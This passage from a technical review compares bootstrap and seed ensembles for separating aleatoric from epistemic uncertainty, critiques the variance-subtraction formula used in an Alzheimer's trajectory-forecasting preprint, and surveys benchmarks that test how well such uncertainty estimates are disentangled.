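Bayesian mutual information is defined using the probability distribution over a network's weights given the data, which is infeasible to compute exactly for a large network. Jain and Bates replace this distribution with a bootstrap. They draw Dirichlet weights for the training cases, train a network to maximise the weighted likelihood, and repeat this B times. They then estimate the mutual information by subtracting the average entropy of the B predictions from the entropy of the average prediction. As the number of training cases grows, the ratio of the Bayesian mutual information to this estimate tends to 1.

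The proof needs strong assumptions besides independent cases. Exactly one setting of the network's weights must reproduce the true probabilities. Predictions must change smoothly with the weights, and training must come very close to the best fit each time. Neural networks violate the uniqueness assumption, because swapping two internal units along with their connections changes the weights but not the predictions. Jain and Bates concede that their assumptions are doubtful for deep networks and that a large-sample result offers less support when data are few. Their demonstration that the bootstrap matches the Bayesian answer uses logistic regression with two weights, where these difficulties do not arise.

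The bootstrap estimate splits exactly into two parts. The resampling part is the disagreement between data sets after averaging the predictions over many seeds for each reweighted data set, and the seed part is the disagreement between seeds within each data set. To measure both, Jain and Bates trained a seed ensemble of ten networks on each of ten reweighted data sets, plus another ten on the original data, for 110 networks per task. For ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, they could use only four of each.

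| Training data | Cases | Resampling part relative to seed part | Ordinary seed ensemble relative to seed part | Rank correlation of seed ensemble and seed part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 50,000 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 1.28 million | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 900 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| AG News (news articles) | 120,000 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

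The ratios are slopes of lines fitted across the test cases. Training randomness contributed more than resampling in all four tasks, and an ordinary seed ensemble recovered most of that contribution. Together, the slopes imply that the seed ensemble recovered very roughly 54 per cent of the whole bootstrap estimate for the skin lesions and 78 per cent for CIFAR-10. Jain and Bates conclude that seed ensembles work well because they capture the larger of the two contributions.

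The resampling ratios are probably too high, because an average over ten seeds still contains a tenth of the seed variance, which is counted as a difference between data sets. If small differences in entropy behave like variances, as the formula above implies, the ratio is about 0.1 too high with ten seeds and 0.25 too high with four. The corrected ratio would be about 0.25 instead of 0.50 for ImageNet (four seeds) and about 0.45 instead of 0.55 for the skin lesions (ten seeds).

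The rank correlations are less reassuring than they look because they compare the seed ensemble with only the seed part, not the full estimate. A seed ensemble could rank patients almost perfectly by the seed part and still miss those, like the 52-year-old man, whose forecasts depend mainly on which patients were in the study.

Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, found a different balance for numerical outcomes. They fitted a model to real data on protein structure and simulated new outcomes from it as if it were the truth. They then trained 50 networks on identical outcomes and another 50 on outcomes simulated afresh for each network, and compared the variances of the forecasts. With fewer than 5,000 training cases, chance variation in the outcomes contributed more to the variance than training randomness did. This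 contribution also shrank more slowly than theory predicts, roughly with the square root of the number of cases. The simulations kept the same inputs, so they excluded the further variation from recruiting different people.

The type of data may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. A photograph of a cat nearly always has the label "cat", so a network learns much the same thing from a new sample of photographs. Patients with similar measurements can have very different dementia scores, so a network may learn something noticeably different from a new sample of patients. Many clinical cohorts are also small, with fewer than 5,000 patients. The smallest of Jain and Bates's data sets, with 900 skin lesions, had the largest resampling part, which fits this explanation. Seed ensembles are therefore more likely to understate epistemic uncertainty in a dementia cohort than the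 photograph results suggest.

### The cost in accuracy

Bootstrap ensembles tend to forecast less accurately than seed ensembles. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2017) reported worse results when the training data were drawn with replacement, and recommended training every member on all the data. Hauptvogel and Igel (2024), in *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles*, compared the two approaches on seven combinations of network and data, and resampling lowered accuracy in every one. One task was to detect sight-threatening diabetic disease in photographs of the retina. The seed ensemble was right 91.1 per cent of the time and the bootstrap ensemble 89.4 per cent. A single network trained on all the photographs reached 89.5 per cent, so resampling removed the ensemble's gain in accuracy.

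The missing 37 per cent of cases does not seem to fully explain why bootstrapping performs poorly. Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020), in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, adjusted for the share of distinct cases and still found no advantage over simpler methods. Dirichlet weights, which leave no one out, also lower performance. In Jain and Bates's experiments, they reduced the average accuracy of a single network on CIFAR-10 from 83 to 80 per cent, and the AUROC for skin lesions from 0.81 to 0.79. The noise added by unequal random weights may explain this. In a calculation for simple averages, either bootstrap or Dirichlet weights make the average about as noisy as an ordinary one over half as many patients.

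For numerical outcomes, Sluijterman and colleagues compared a seed ensemble with an ordinary bootstrap ensemble on simulated versions of eight standard data sets. The bootstrap ensemble's typical error was 3 to 38 per cent larger on all eight.

They also tested the uncertainty estimates, using confidence intervals for the true mean outcome of cases with given measurements. Such an interval should reflect only epistemic uncertainty, whereas a prediction interval for one patient's score must also include aleatoric uncertainty. They had simulated the data, so they knew the true means and could count how often a nominal 80 per cent interval contained them over 100 repetitions. Their score is the average squared gap between the actual coverage and 80 per cent, so zero is perfect. On concrete-strength data, the seed ensemble scored 0.082 and the ordinary bootstrap 0.33. The bootstrap was worse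 on all eight data sets, although it included a source of variation that the seed ensemble leaves out. An interval around a less accurate forecast can miss the true mean even if its width is about right.

### A bootstrap that keeps the original forecast

Sluijterman and colleagues therefore designed a method that estimates the two sources of variation separately and leaves the forecast alone. It works as follows.

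1. Train a seed ensemble on the real data, but save a copy of each member when 70 per cent of its training is complete.
2. Use each finished member to simulate a new outcome for every training case, drawn from the bell curve that the member predicts for that case.
3. Return to the saved copy and repeat the last 30 per cent of training on the simulated outcomes.
4. For a new patient, compare each member's forecast before and after retraining. The average squared difference estimates the variance due to the data.
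5. Estimate the variance due to training randomness from the spread of the original members, as in an ordinary seed ensemble.

The method depends on retraining each network from a copy saved late in training. A network retrained from scratch might settle on quite different weights, and the change in its forecast would then mix the effect of the new outcomes with that of the new start. A network retrained from a late copy usually stays near its original solution. The service forecasts with only the original members, so its accuracy is the same as the seed ensemble's. Training takes 30 per cent longer, and each new patient requires twice as many runs.

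The variance of the ensemble's average forecast is then

data variance + training variance / M

Averaging reduces only the second term, because all M original members trained on the same data and share whatever was unusual about it. A seed ensemble therefore measures the variation that averaging largely removes, but not the variation due to the training data, which remains. Jain and Bates advise that developers may reduce uncertainty more by adding members than by collecting data, but this advice is less useful once an ensemble has ten or twenty members, because little training variance is left to remove.

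On the concrete data, the new method scored 0.026, against 0.082 for the seed ensemble, and its confidence intervals were better on seven of the eight data sets. In a separate check on four data sets, Sluijterman and colleagues compared the sum of the two variance estimates with the true total and reported agreement within roughly 10 per cent. Their figures show this for three of the four, but on the fourth, a simulated robot arm, the estimates add up to 0.0033 against a true value of 0.0027, which is about 22 per cent too high.

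The choice to repeat 30 per cent of the training is somewhat arbitrary, and it affects the width of the intervals. On simulated house prices, repeating 40 per cent of the training rather than 10 per cent made the 80 per cent confidence intervals about 30 per cent wider. The method also relies on the network's own estimate of the noise. If a member predicts too narrow a curve for young patients, their simulated outcomes vary too little, and so does the retrained forecast.

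Clinical use would need two adaptations that the paper does not test. If the ensemble members are mixture density networks, the software would have to draw the simulated outcomes from the full mixture. If patients have repeated visits, it would have to simulate all of a patient's visits jointly, because separate draws would treat the visits as independent, as resampling visits does.

### Choosing an ensemble

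A seed ensemble is the better choice when the forecast itself matters most, when the training set is large, or when the outcome has little noise. It trains every network on all the data and needs no change to existing training software. For some purposes, a single network is enough. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, found that a single network was highly competitive at deciding which photographs a classifier should decline to label, but a seed ensemble was clearly better at recognising photographs of an unfamiliar kind.

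A bootstrap is worth using when the cohort is small, the outcome is noisy, and the aim is to measure how much a forecast depends on which patients joined the study. Much dementia research fits this description, and Hariharan and colleagues compared four ways of training ensemble members in that field. The bootstrap networks need not supply the forecast. A team with 1,000 patients and time to train 25 networks could train five on all the patients for the forecast and twenty on resampled or reweighted patients for the epistemic estimate. With twenty networks, the estimate would have a relative standard error of about 32 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for five. It would be somewhat too large for the five-network forecast, because averaging reduces training randomness, but it would include the variation between patient samples, which cannot be measured from five networks trained on the same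 patients.

If the outcome is a number and there is time for only five or ten training runs, the method of Sluijterman and colleagues makes better use of them. Its estimates are still noisy with so few members, and like any ensemble, it misses errors that all the members share. It is better suited to describing the uncertainty of forecasts across a group of patients than to deciding which of two similar patients a specialist should see.

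## Combining the two estimates in a forecast over several visits

So far, each forecast has predicted one future value, such as a dementia score a year ahead. A five-year forecast usually proceeds visit by visit, with each predicted visit used as an input to the next. Chance variation at an early visit therefore affects all the later ones, which makes the two kinds of uncertainty harder to separate. Hariharan, Gowda and Anala's Alzheimer's preprint separates them with a formula that is correct for a single visit. Over several visits, the formula as printed counts some of the disease's own unpredictability as epistemic uncertainty.

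### From a patient's history to 200 possible futures

The data come from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a long-running North American study that follows people with and without memory problems through repeated scans and tests. Hariharan and colleagues used the 2,039 participants who had at least three visits. They trained the model on 70 per cent of them, tuned it on 15 per cent and tested it on the remaining 15 per cent, keeping all of a participant's visits in the same group. They filled in missing measurements with values from an earlier or later visit. Some inputs may therefore contain a measurement made after the date of the forecast, and copying in either direction makes a patient's course look smoother than it was.

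The model has two parts. The encoder reads all of a patient's visits to date and condenses them into 64 numbers, called the context vector. It is a Temporal Fusion Transformer, a type of network designed for forecasting from time series, and it learns by predicting the diagnosis at the next visit. The generator uses the context vector to simulate the next five years in ten steps of six months. Each step works as follows:

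1. The generator takes in the context vector, the previous visit's values and diagnosis, and its own running memory of the simulated course so far.
2. It outputs a three-component mixture for the dementia score, the orientation score and hippocampal volume.
3. The software picks one component at random, according to the weights, and draws the three values from that component's bell curves. It also draws a diagnosis.
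4. The drawn values and diagnosis become the "previous visit" for the next step.

Ten steps make one trajectory, a possible five-year course. Each of the five ensemble members produces 40 trajectories per patient, for a total of 200. Hariharan and colleagues built the generator so that the diagnosis can only stay the same or worsen by one stage at a time. If the generator samples dementia at six months for a patient with MCI, that patient therefore has dementia at all nine remaining visits in the trajectory.

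During training, the generator received each patient's real previous values, a practice called teacher forcing. In a forecast it receives its own draws, which can include combinations of values that no training patient had. The 90 per cent intervals were still reasonable on the ADNI test patients. They contained the true value 94.1 per cent of the time for the dementia score, 96.5 per cent for orientation and 89.4 per cent for hippocampal volume. The average interval for the dementia score widened from 1.49 at six months to 3.82 at five years, in the study's rescaled units.

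### The reported split

Averaged over all test records and all ten steps, aleatoric uncertainty was much the larger part.

| Quantity | Aleatoric standard deviation | Epistemic standard deviation | Epistemic fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia score | 0.913 | 0.275 | 10.3% |
| Orientation score | 0.910 | 0.224 | 7.9% |
| Hippocampal volume | 0.447 | 0.109 | 8.2% |

The fractions do not follow directly from the other two columns. Squaring the standard deviations to get variances gives 8.3, 5.7 and 5.6 per cent. This may not be a mistake, because the team may have calculated a fraction for each record and step and then averaged them, which can give a different result from the ratio of the averages. If so, the choice of average alone changes the hippocampal figure by almost half.

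A small epistemic fraction also does not rule out errors that all the members share, and this model has at least one. Among MCI patients in the test set, the median simulated time to dementia was 2.0 years, while the established figure for ADNI is 3 to 5 years. Hariharan and colleagues suspect that the cause is how they cut patients' histories into training cases. A patient who stays in the study longer supplies more cases, including many from around and after conversion, so the generator may have learned that conversion is usually close. Every member learned from cases cut in this way, so they probably all forecast conversion too early, and their agreement would count as low epistemic uncertainty.

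### Four ways to make the members differ

Hariharan and colleagues worried that networks trained for the same task would end up too similar for their disagreement to be informative. They compared four ways of training the five ensemble members and measured how much the encoders' context vectors differed.

| Strategy | How the members differ | Diversity gain |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | Different seeds only | 0.042 |
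| Disagreement regularisation | A penalty in training for similar context vectors | 0.041 |
| Bootstrap | Each member trains on its own resample | 0.082 |
| Dropout in variable selection | Random masking in the part of the encoder that weighs the inputs | 0.035 |

Hariharan and colleagues chose the bootstrap because it had the largest diversity gain and the highest epistemic fractions for two of the three quantities. It was also the only strategy with a negative average cosine similarity, at −0.041. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The researchers conclude that the bootstrap encoders "actively diverge".

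That conclusion requires each of the 64 numbers to represent the same thing in every encoder, which separate training doesn't ensure. Suppose the encoders output only two numbers. One might put memory loss first and brain shrinkage second, and represent a patient as (1, 0), while another uses the reverse order and represents the same patient as (0, 1). The cosine similarity is 0, but the forecasts can be identical because each generator learns to use its own encoder's output. A third encoder might keep the first one's order but reverse the signs, giving (−1, 0). Its similarity to the first would be −1, and the forecasts could still agree.

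The reported average cosine of −0.041 is close to what unrelated axes would produce. The cosine of two random directions in 64 dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.125. Five encoders form ten pairs, so the average over the pairs has a standard deviation of about 0.04 for any one patient. Five vectors that diverged as far as possible would average −0.25. If the diversity gains are on the same scale, the bootstrap's lead of 0.04 over joint training is also about the size of a chance difference. Hariharan and colleagues do not report how much the gains varied when they repeated the training.

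Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Uncertainty*, raise a similar objection to measuring disagreement by comparing networks' weights. Large networks have more weights than they need, so the weights can differ even when every network has learned the task as well as possible. *Mind the Uncertainty* compares the networks' predictions instead. For dementia forecasts, that would mean comparing the members' mean scores for the same patient. To compare the encoders themselves, a team could calculate how similar each pair of patients is in one encoder's output and check whether the same pairs are similar in another's. Reordering the axes or changing their signs does not affect that comparison.

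The higher epistemic fraction is not evidence for the bootstrap either, because a larger estimate is better only if the smaller ones were too low. Stopping training early, while each network still depended heavily on its random starting weights, would also raise the fraction. To show that the bootstrap's estimate is more accurate, Hariharan and colleagues would need simulated patients for whom they knew the true fraction, or a comparison of how well each strategy's estimates matched errors on held-out patients.

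The bootstrap may well be the right choice anyway, because a seed ensemble tends to miss much of the epistemic uncertainty when the training set is small (here, only about 1,400 participants) and the outcomes are noisy.

### Which ensemble produced the results

The preprint describes its ensemble in two incompatible ways. In the methods section, the members are five generators trained on the same data with different seeds, while the encoder's weights stay fixed. In the results section, each member is a complete encoder and generator trained on its own bootstrap resample. The results tables are labelled "bootstrap", so the second description probably applies to the figures above.

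The difference affects what the epistemic estimate can detect. If all five generators received their context vectors from one encoder, an error in how that encoder represents young patients would affect all five in the same way and cause no disagreement among them. Hariharan and colleagues add to the doubt by listing the ensemble's scope as a limitation and saying that ensembles of the full pipeline could capture more uncertainty about how the model represents a patient.

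They also do not specify whether they resampled participants or single training cases. A participant with six visits supplies five cases, one for each visit after the first. As the previous section explained, resampling single cases would make the members differ less than one would expect from a bootstrap.

### Subtracting one variance from another

For each future visit, Hariharan and colleagues calculate the epistemic estimate by subtraction:

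epistemic = variance of the 200 sampled values − average of the five members' mixture variances

The second term uses the analytic formula from the section on mixture networks, which adds the variance within components and the variance between them. If the result is negative, it is set to zero.

For a forecast of one visit, this subtraction is the law of total variance rearranged. *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) gives the same subtraction for single predictions. Casali and colleagues also used five mixture networks and made single predictions, but they calculated the variance of the five means directly and used pooled samples only to build prediction intervals. The two methods give the same result apart from sampling noise.

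In a forecast over several visits, subtracting the analytic variance from the variance of the samples does not isolate the epistemic uncertainty, because the analytic formula covers only part of the randomness in the forecast. At the fourth visit, for instance, the generator outputs a mixture that depends on the values it received for the third, so the mixture's variance measures only the uncertainty that remains once the third visit is known. The 200 sampled values at the fourth visit also differ because their values at the first three visits differed. The subtraction removes the noise added at the fourth visit but leaves the noise from earlier visits in the epistemic estimate.

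*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* models an outcome with two sources of chance, a random hidden input and noise added at the end. Its aleatoric term includes both, and its epistemic term includes only the effect of the network's weights. The earlier draws in a trajectory work like the hidden input, so by the same rule their effect is aleatoric.

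### A case with identical members

To see the size of the error, suppose all five members are identical networks, so the true between-member variance is zero. The first simulated value has mean 0 and variance 1. The second equals the first plus independent noise with variance 1.

The variance of the second value across all trajectories is 1 + 1 = 2. Once the first value is fixed, the mixture for the second has a variance of only 1, as does each member's prediction. Subtraction gives 2 − 1 = 1, an epistemic fraction of 50 per cent, even though the networks never disagree. If the process continues in the same way, the total variance at the tenth visit is 10 and the analytic variance is still 1, so the epistemic fraction is 90 per cent.

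The formula's result also changes little when the members really disagree. Suppose instead that the variance across the members' mean forecasts for the second visit is 0.2.

| At the second visit | Identical members | Disagreeing members |
|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Average analytic variance | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Epistemic variance by subtraction | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Epistemic fraction by subtraction | 50% | 55% |
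| True epistemic fraction | 0% | 9% |

A clinic that saw 50 per cent for one patient and 55 per cent for another would treat them almost the same, even though the networks agree completely about the first patient and noticeably disagree about the second.

### Do the published fractions contain this error?

This criticism applies to the equations as printed. The software may have calculated something else, and the preprint's data availability statement covers how to obtain the patients' data but does not mention code. The text does say that the analytic variance is computed at each step "in a single forward pass without sampling", which fits the reading above. A single pass needs fixed values for the previous visit, whether sampled or averaged, so it leaves out the uncertainty about them.

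The published figures differ from those in the simple example. The 90 per cent interval of a normal distribution is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so the interval widths for the dementia score imply a total variance of roughly 0.21 at six months and 1.35 at five years. If each visit had added noise with a variance of 0.21, subtracting this from the total variance would have given an epistemic fraction of about 85 per cent at the last visit, but the reported average is 10.3 per cent. Either the noise in a single step grew almost as fast as the total variance, or the software did not follow the printed formula.

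Some growth in the aleatoric standard deviation is plausible, because the steps become noisier as more simulated patients decline. At the first step, the component for active decline has a standard deviation of 0.781, against 0.248 for the component for stable patients. But the average aleatoric standard deviation, 0.913, is higher than either. It is also higher than the 0.81 that the average interval width implies for both kinds of uncertainty together. This could happen if the forecasts are skewed or heavy-tailed, since the conversion from widths assumes a bell curve, or if the code differs from the formula.

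If the formula is accurate, the reported epistemic variance is the true between-member variance plus the noise from earlier visits, so 10.3 per cent is closer to an upper limit on the members' disagreement than an estimate of it. Hariharan and colleagues could learn much by publishing the fraction for the first visit alone, where the subtraction is valid because no simulated visit comes before it.

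### What happens to negative values

Sampling noise adds further error. A variance calculated from 200 draws has a standard error of about 10 per cent. Suppose the members agree completely, the forecast covers one visit and the true total variance is 1. Subtraction should give 0, but it will typically miss by about 0.1, and about half of the results will be negative.

Setting negative estimates to zero removes the errors in one direction and keeps those in the other. If the true value is zero and the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the average after this step is s/√(2π), or about 0.4s. Here that is 0.04, so identical networks would appear to have an epistemic fraction of about 4 per cent. A true fraction of 5 per cent would come out at about 7 per cent on average, and one of 10 per cent at nearly 11. This bias is large enough to matter for reported fractions of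 8 to 10 per cent, and averaging over more patients does not remove it because it is in the same direction for all of them.

A negative variance estimate on one patient's chart is meaningless, and setting it to zero does little harm. For a group average, the team should keep the negative values because they offset positive errors in other patients' estimates.

### Using whole trajectories

The remedy is to simulate each trajectory from start to finish with a single bootstrap member and compare the members only afterwards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018) describes this for simulated robots, whose controller tries out sequences of actions in a learned model before it acts. The aleatoric variance at any step is the variance among trajectories from the same member, averaged over the members, and the epistemic variance is the variance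 of the members' average trajectories.

The paper also tests a version in which each trajectory switches to a random member at every step. That version cannot separate the two uncertainties, because every trajectory mixes predictions from different members. It can also understate the disagreement between members. Suppose the members differ about the average decline per visit, with a variance of 0.02, and each visit adds noise with a variance of 1. If each trajectory keeps one member, a member that predicts too fast a decline repeats the error at every visit. After ten visits, the variance between members is 10² × 0.02 = 2 and the noise variance is 10, so the epistemic fraction rises from 2 per cent at the first visit to 17 per cent. If the trajectories switched members at every visit, the differences would mostly cancel and contribute only 10 × 0.02 = 0.2.

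In the Alzheimer's model each member already generates its own 40 trajectories, so the calculation for a given visit is straightforward:

1. For each member, calculate the mean and the variance of its 40 values.
2. Average the five variances to get the aleatoric estimate.
3. Calculate the variance of the five means, dividing by 4.
4. Subtract the aleatoric estimate divided by 40, and use the result as the epistemic estimate.

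The last step is necessary because a mean of 40 random values varies by chance even when the members are identical. In that example, each member's variance at the second visit is about 2, so the five means differ with an expected variance of 2/40 = 0.05. Subtracting 0.05 leaves the correct value of zero on average. For identical members, the standard error of the result is slightly under 2 per cent of the total variance, compared with 10 per cent for the original subtraction. More trajectories per member would reduce it further, but would not remove the imprecision that comes from having only five members.

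Hariharan and colleagues could keep their analytic formula if they added a term for the noise from earlier visits, which the printed version leaves out of the aleatoric estimate. For each trajectory, the software would record the mean and variance of the mixture at the visit in question. A member's full variance is the average of those mixture variances plus the missing term, which is the variance of the mixture means across the member's trajectories. In the example, the full variance is 1 + 1 = 2.

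Vlastelica and colleagues avoid the subtraction differently. Their trajectories do switch between members, so they measure the two uncertainties separately. For the aleatoric estimate, they average the one-step variances along the sampled trajectories. For the epistemic estimate, they carry the average prediction forward, feed it to every member at each step, and measure how much the members' outputs differ. This estimate is correctly zero when the members are identical. However, the aleatoric estimate includes only the noise from the latest step (1 instead of 2 in the example), and the two estimates do not add up to the total variance, so they cannot provide an epistemic fraction.

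The average course is also a poor guide when a disease can take two courses. If some patients stay stable and others decline quickly, the average lies between them, where there may be few real patients. The members' predictions of what happens next could differ widely for a patient in that position, even though they are similar for both actual courses. Whole trajectories avoid this problem because each one follows a course that is possible under the model.

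For the Alzheimer's study, the correction would need no new training, and no new simulations if the team kept the 200 trajectories for each patient. It would also have to cover the comparisons between patient groups and between ADNI and OASIS-3, the external cohort. If those comparisons used the printed formula, a group whose disease is noisier from visit to visit would have a higher epistemic variance even if the five networks agreed about its patients.

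## Checking that the two estimates are separate

Even when calculated correctly, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates can rise and fall together across patients, so they may not measure different things. A clinic that ordered new scans in response to the aleatoric estimate and recruited patients in response to the epistemic estimate would then be basing both decisions on the same information.

de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, set two requirements for a useful split. Each estimate should rise with its own kind of uncertainty, which they call consistency, and should not respond when only the other kind changes, which they call orthogonality. Researchers often test consistency alone, which is too easy. A method that reported the total variance as both estimates would pass, because the total rises whichever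 kind of uncertainty increases.

Nobody can observe the true aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty in a prediction for a real patient, so the checks use simulated patients, change the real training data in a way that should affect only one kind of uncertainty, or examine how the two estimates vary together across patients.

### Simulated patients with known noise

In a simulation the team chooses the true relationship and the noise, so it knows what the aleatoric estimate should be. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman run such a test in *Position*, using a single input between 0 and 1. Below 0.4 the true curve oscillates steeply and the outcomes have almost no noise, while above 0.4 the curve is smooth and the noise grows. A good method should give a high epistemic estimate below 0.4 and a high aleatoric estimate above it.

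On the left, the seed ensemble's forecasts missed the true curve, but its epistemic estimate was low. Its aleatoric estimate was well above the true noise, which was close to zero.

Jiménez and colleagues also measured how much the fitted networks vary. They drew 20 separate data sets and trained ten networks on each, so the spread of the 200 forecasts reflects both the choice of data and the randomness of training. A ten-member seed ensemble and bootstrap ensembles both underestimated this spread. For real data, they suggest splitting the cohort into separate parts and training on each. This is a rough substitute in a clinical cohort, because splitting 1,400 participants 20 ways leaves 70 per part, and networks trained on 70 people vary far more than networks trained on 1,400.

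A clinical team could keep its patients' real measurements and simulate their outcomes, with a noise variance of 1 for some patients and 4 for others. The network would pass if its aleatoric estimates were close to the correct value for each group. An estimate of 2.5 for everyone would mean that the network had not learned which patients' outcomes were noisier. If the estimates were too high mainly where patients were scarce, epistemic uncertainty would be inflating them.

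### Fewer patients, then noisier outcomes

The next two checks use real outcomes. To see what to expect, suppose the network only has to estimate the average outcome of n similar patients, whose outcomes have variance σ². The aleatoric variance is σ², and the variance of the estimated average is σ²/n.

| Training patients | Noise variance | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Epistemic fraction |
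|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 25 | 1 | 1 | 0.04 | 3.8% |
| 100 | 4 | 4 | 0.04 | 1.0% |

The team retrains the network on smaller random subsets of the training data and forecasts for the same test patients each time. As the subsets shrink, the epistemic estimate should rise and the aleatoric estimate should stay level, as in the first two rows. de Jong and colleagues trained each method on seven fractions of the data, from 1 to 100 per cent. They trained for more passes on the smaller subsets, because a network that stops training too early fits badly regardless of the number of cases.

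The check fails if the epistemic estimate stays flat as the training set grows, which means that the ensemble members make similar predictions even when trained on very little data. It also fails if the aleatoric estimate changes with the size of the training set. The subtraction formula printed by Hariharan and colleagues would fail differently at later visits. Its epistemic estimate would level off well above zero because the noise from earlier visits does not shrink as patients are added.

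For the noise check, de Jong and colleagues randomly swapped the labels of 0 to 100 per cent of the training cases, in steps of 10. If the outcome is a number, such as a dementia score, the team can instead add random numbers with a variance of 3 to the training outcomes, which should raise the aleatoric estimate by 3. The inputs have to stay unchanged, because adding noise to an input such as last year's score would also remove information from it.

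de Jong and colleagues expect the epistemic estimate to stay about the same under added noise. This holds for mutual information, the entropy-based measure for categories. A risk p estimated from n patients has variance p(1 − p)/n, and the large-sample approximation of Jain and Bates then gives a mutual information of 1/(2n), whatever the risk. It does not hold for variances. In the third row of the table the epistemic variance has quadrupled, because noisier outcomes make an average harder to estimate, but the epistemic fraction is still 1 per cent. For a dementia score, it is therefore the fraction that should stay level. Even that is approximate, because disagreement caused by random starting weights need not grow in proportion to the noise. A fraction that climbs steeply suggests that each network is memorising its own noise.

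### One score for both experiments

de Jong and colleagues combine the two experiments into an uncertainty disentanglement error. They use the loss of accuracy to measure how much uncertainty each experiment has added, and calculate its correlation with the average of each estimate:

error = ¼ × (|r(aleatoric, noise) − 1| + |r(epistemic, size) − 1| + |r(aleatoric, size)| + |r(epistemic, noise)|)

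Here r(aleatoric, noise) is the correlation between the aleatoric estimate and the loss of accuracy as label noise increases. "Size" refers to the experiment with smaller training sets. Perfect separation scores 0. The method that reports the total as both estimates scores (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, a useful reference point for the results.

The team tested four methods on two collections of small images, a table of chemical measurements of wines, and brain recordings. They split each method's uncertainty in two ways. One was the entropy split from the section on ensembles. In the other, the network predicts a bell curve for each category's raw score, then converts the curves to probabilities. The errors below are averages over the four data sets.

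| Method | Entropy split | Bell curves over raw scores |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.460 | 0.729 |
| DropConnect (switches off random connections) | 0.459 | 0.564 |
| Flipout (draws random weights) | 0.363 | 0.507 |
| Seed ensemble of ten networks | 0.434 | 0.590 |

The entropy split was better throughout, but three of its four averages are only slightly below 0.5, the score of a method that separates nothing. The estimates were mostly consistent but fell short on orthogonality, and on the CIFAR-10 photographs the aleatoric estimate usually rose as the training set grew. De Jong and colleagues name seed ensembles as the best method, although Flipout has the lowest average in their table.

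A seed ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet did better, with an error of 0.248. Nearly all of that error came from the correlation of 0.947 between its aleatoric estimate and the loss of accuracy from smaller training sets. Its epistemic estimate passed both tests. An ensemble of three networks that started from the same pretrained weights did badly on CIFAR-10, with an error of 0.545 against 0.332 for networks trained from scratch. Its epistemic estimates were tiny, and each estimate had a correlation above 0.9 with the wrong kind of uncertainty. Medical imaging teams often start from pretrained networks, so they cannot rely on results for networks trained from scratch.

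The score can penalise small changes too heavily because a correlation does not depend on the size of a change. An aleatoric estimate that rose steadily from 0.50 to 0.51 would be penalised as much as one that doubled. Kendall and Gal's aleatoric variance changed by only 4 per cent when they quadrupled the data. Most people would call that a pass, but a correlation calculated from their two values would be perfect. Reporting the size of each change alongside the correlation avoids this problem. The score also uses averages over a whole test set, and de Jong and colleagues acknowledge that a good average does not guarantee separation for individual cases.

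### Correlation across patients

The quickest check, which needs no retraining, is to rank the patients by each estimate and calculate the correlation between the two rankings. This rank correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh applied this check in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), the largest comparison of its kind. They reimplemented nineteen methods and evaluated them on thirteen tasks with photographs. Twelve of the methods produce a spread of predictions that the entropy formula can split into the two estimates. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the estimates ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 across these twelve methods. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.88 for eleven of them. Mucsányi and colleagues conclude that none of the methods separates the two kinds of uncertainty.

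The two estimates can be highly correlated even when a method separates them correctly, because the true uncertainties may be correlated. Suppose the training data contain 400 older patients with a noise variance of 1 and 25 early-onset patients with a noise variance of 4. Dividing each noise variance by the number of patients gives the correct epistemic variances, 0.0025 and 0.16, so the early-onset group has more of both kinds of uncertainty. If scarcer groups tend to be noisier across the whole cohort, perfect estimates will be strongly correlated, and de Jong and colleagues prove a general version of this point. Variances can be correlated even when no group is scarcer than another. If every group had exactly 100 patients, each correct epistemic variance would be one hundredth of the aleatoric variance, and the rank correlation would be 1.

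Mucsányi and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. Ambiguous photographs are also scarce in ImageNet, so the team tried to measure how much correlation is unavoidable. They compared the networks' epistemic estimates with the disagreement among people who labelled the same photographs, and found a rank correlation of at most 0.45. They attribute the correlation above that level, which reaches 0.78 and beyond, to the methods.

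However, 0.45 may be too low a limit. Comparing estimates with a handful of human labels per photograph produces noise and many ties, which both reduce the correlation. When Mucsányi and colleagues tested how well different methods predicted the human disagreement itself, almost all scored between 0.37 and 0.46, so 0.45 is close to the highest score in this comparison. Their stronger evidence comes from pairing an ordinary network's uncertainty with the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far a photograph's internal features lie from those of the training set. The correlation between the two estimates was only 0.15, although the first predicted human disagreement about as well as the other methods did and the second was the best at detecting corrupted photographs.

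A low correlation doesn't prove that the method has separated the two kinds of uncertainty either. If the epistemic estimates were random numbers, they would be uncorrelated with the aleatoric estimates but contain no information about the patients. A high correlation is best used as a warning, and a reason to return to the experiments with smaller and noisier training sets.

### Thirteen methods on chest X-rays

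Baur, Samek and Ma (2025), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty and its Disentanglement in multi-label Chest X-Ray Classification*, repeated this kind of comparison on medical images. They evaluated thirteen methods with two types of network on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays labelled for 14 findings. They ran each method with five random seeds.

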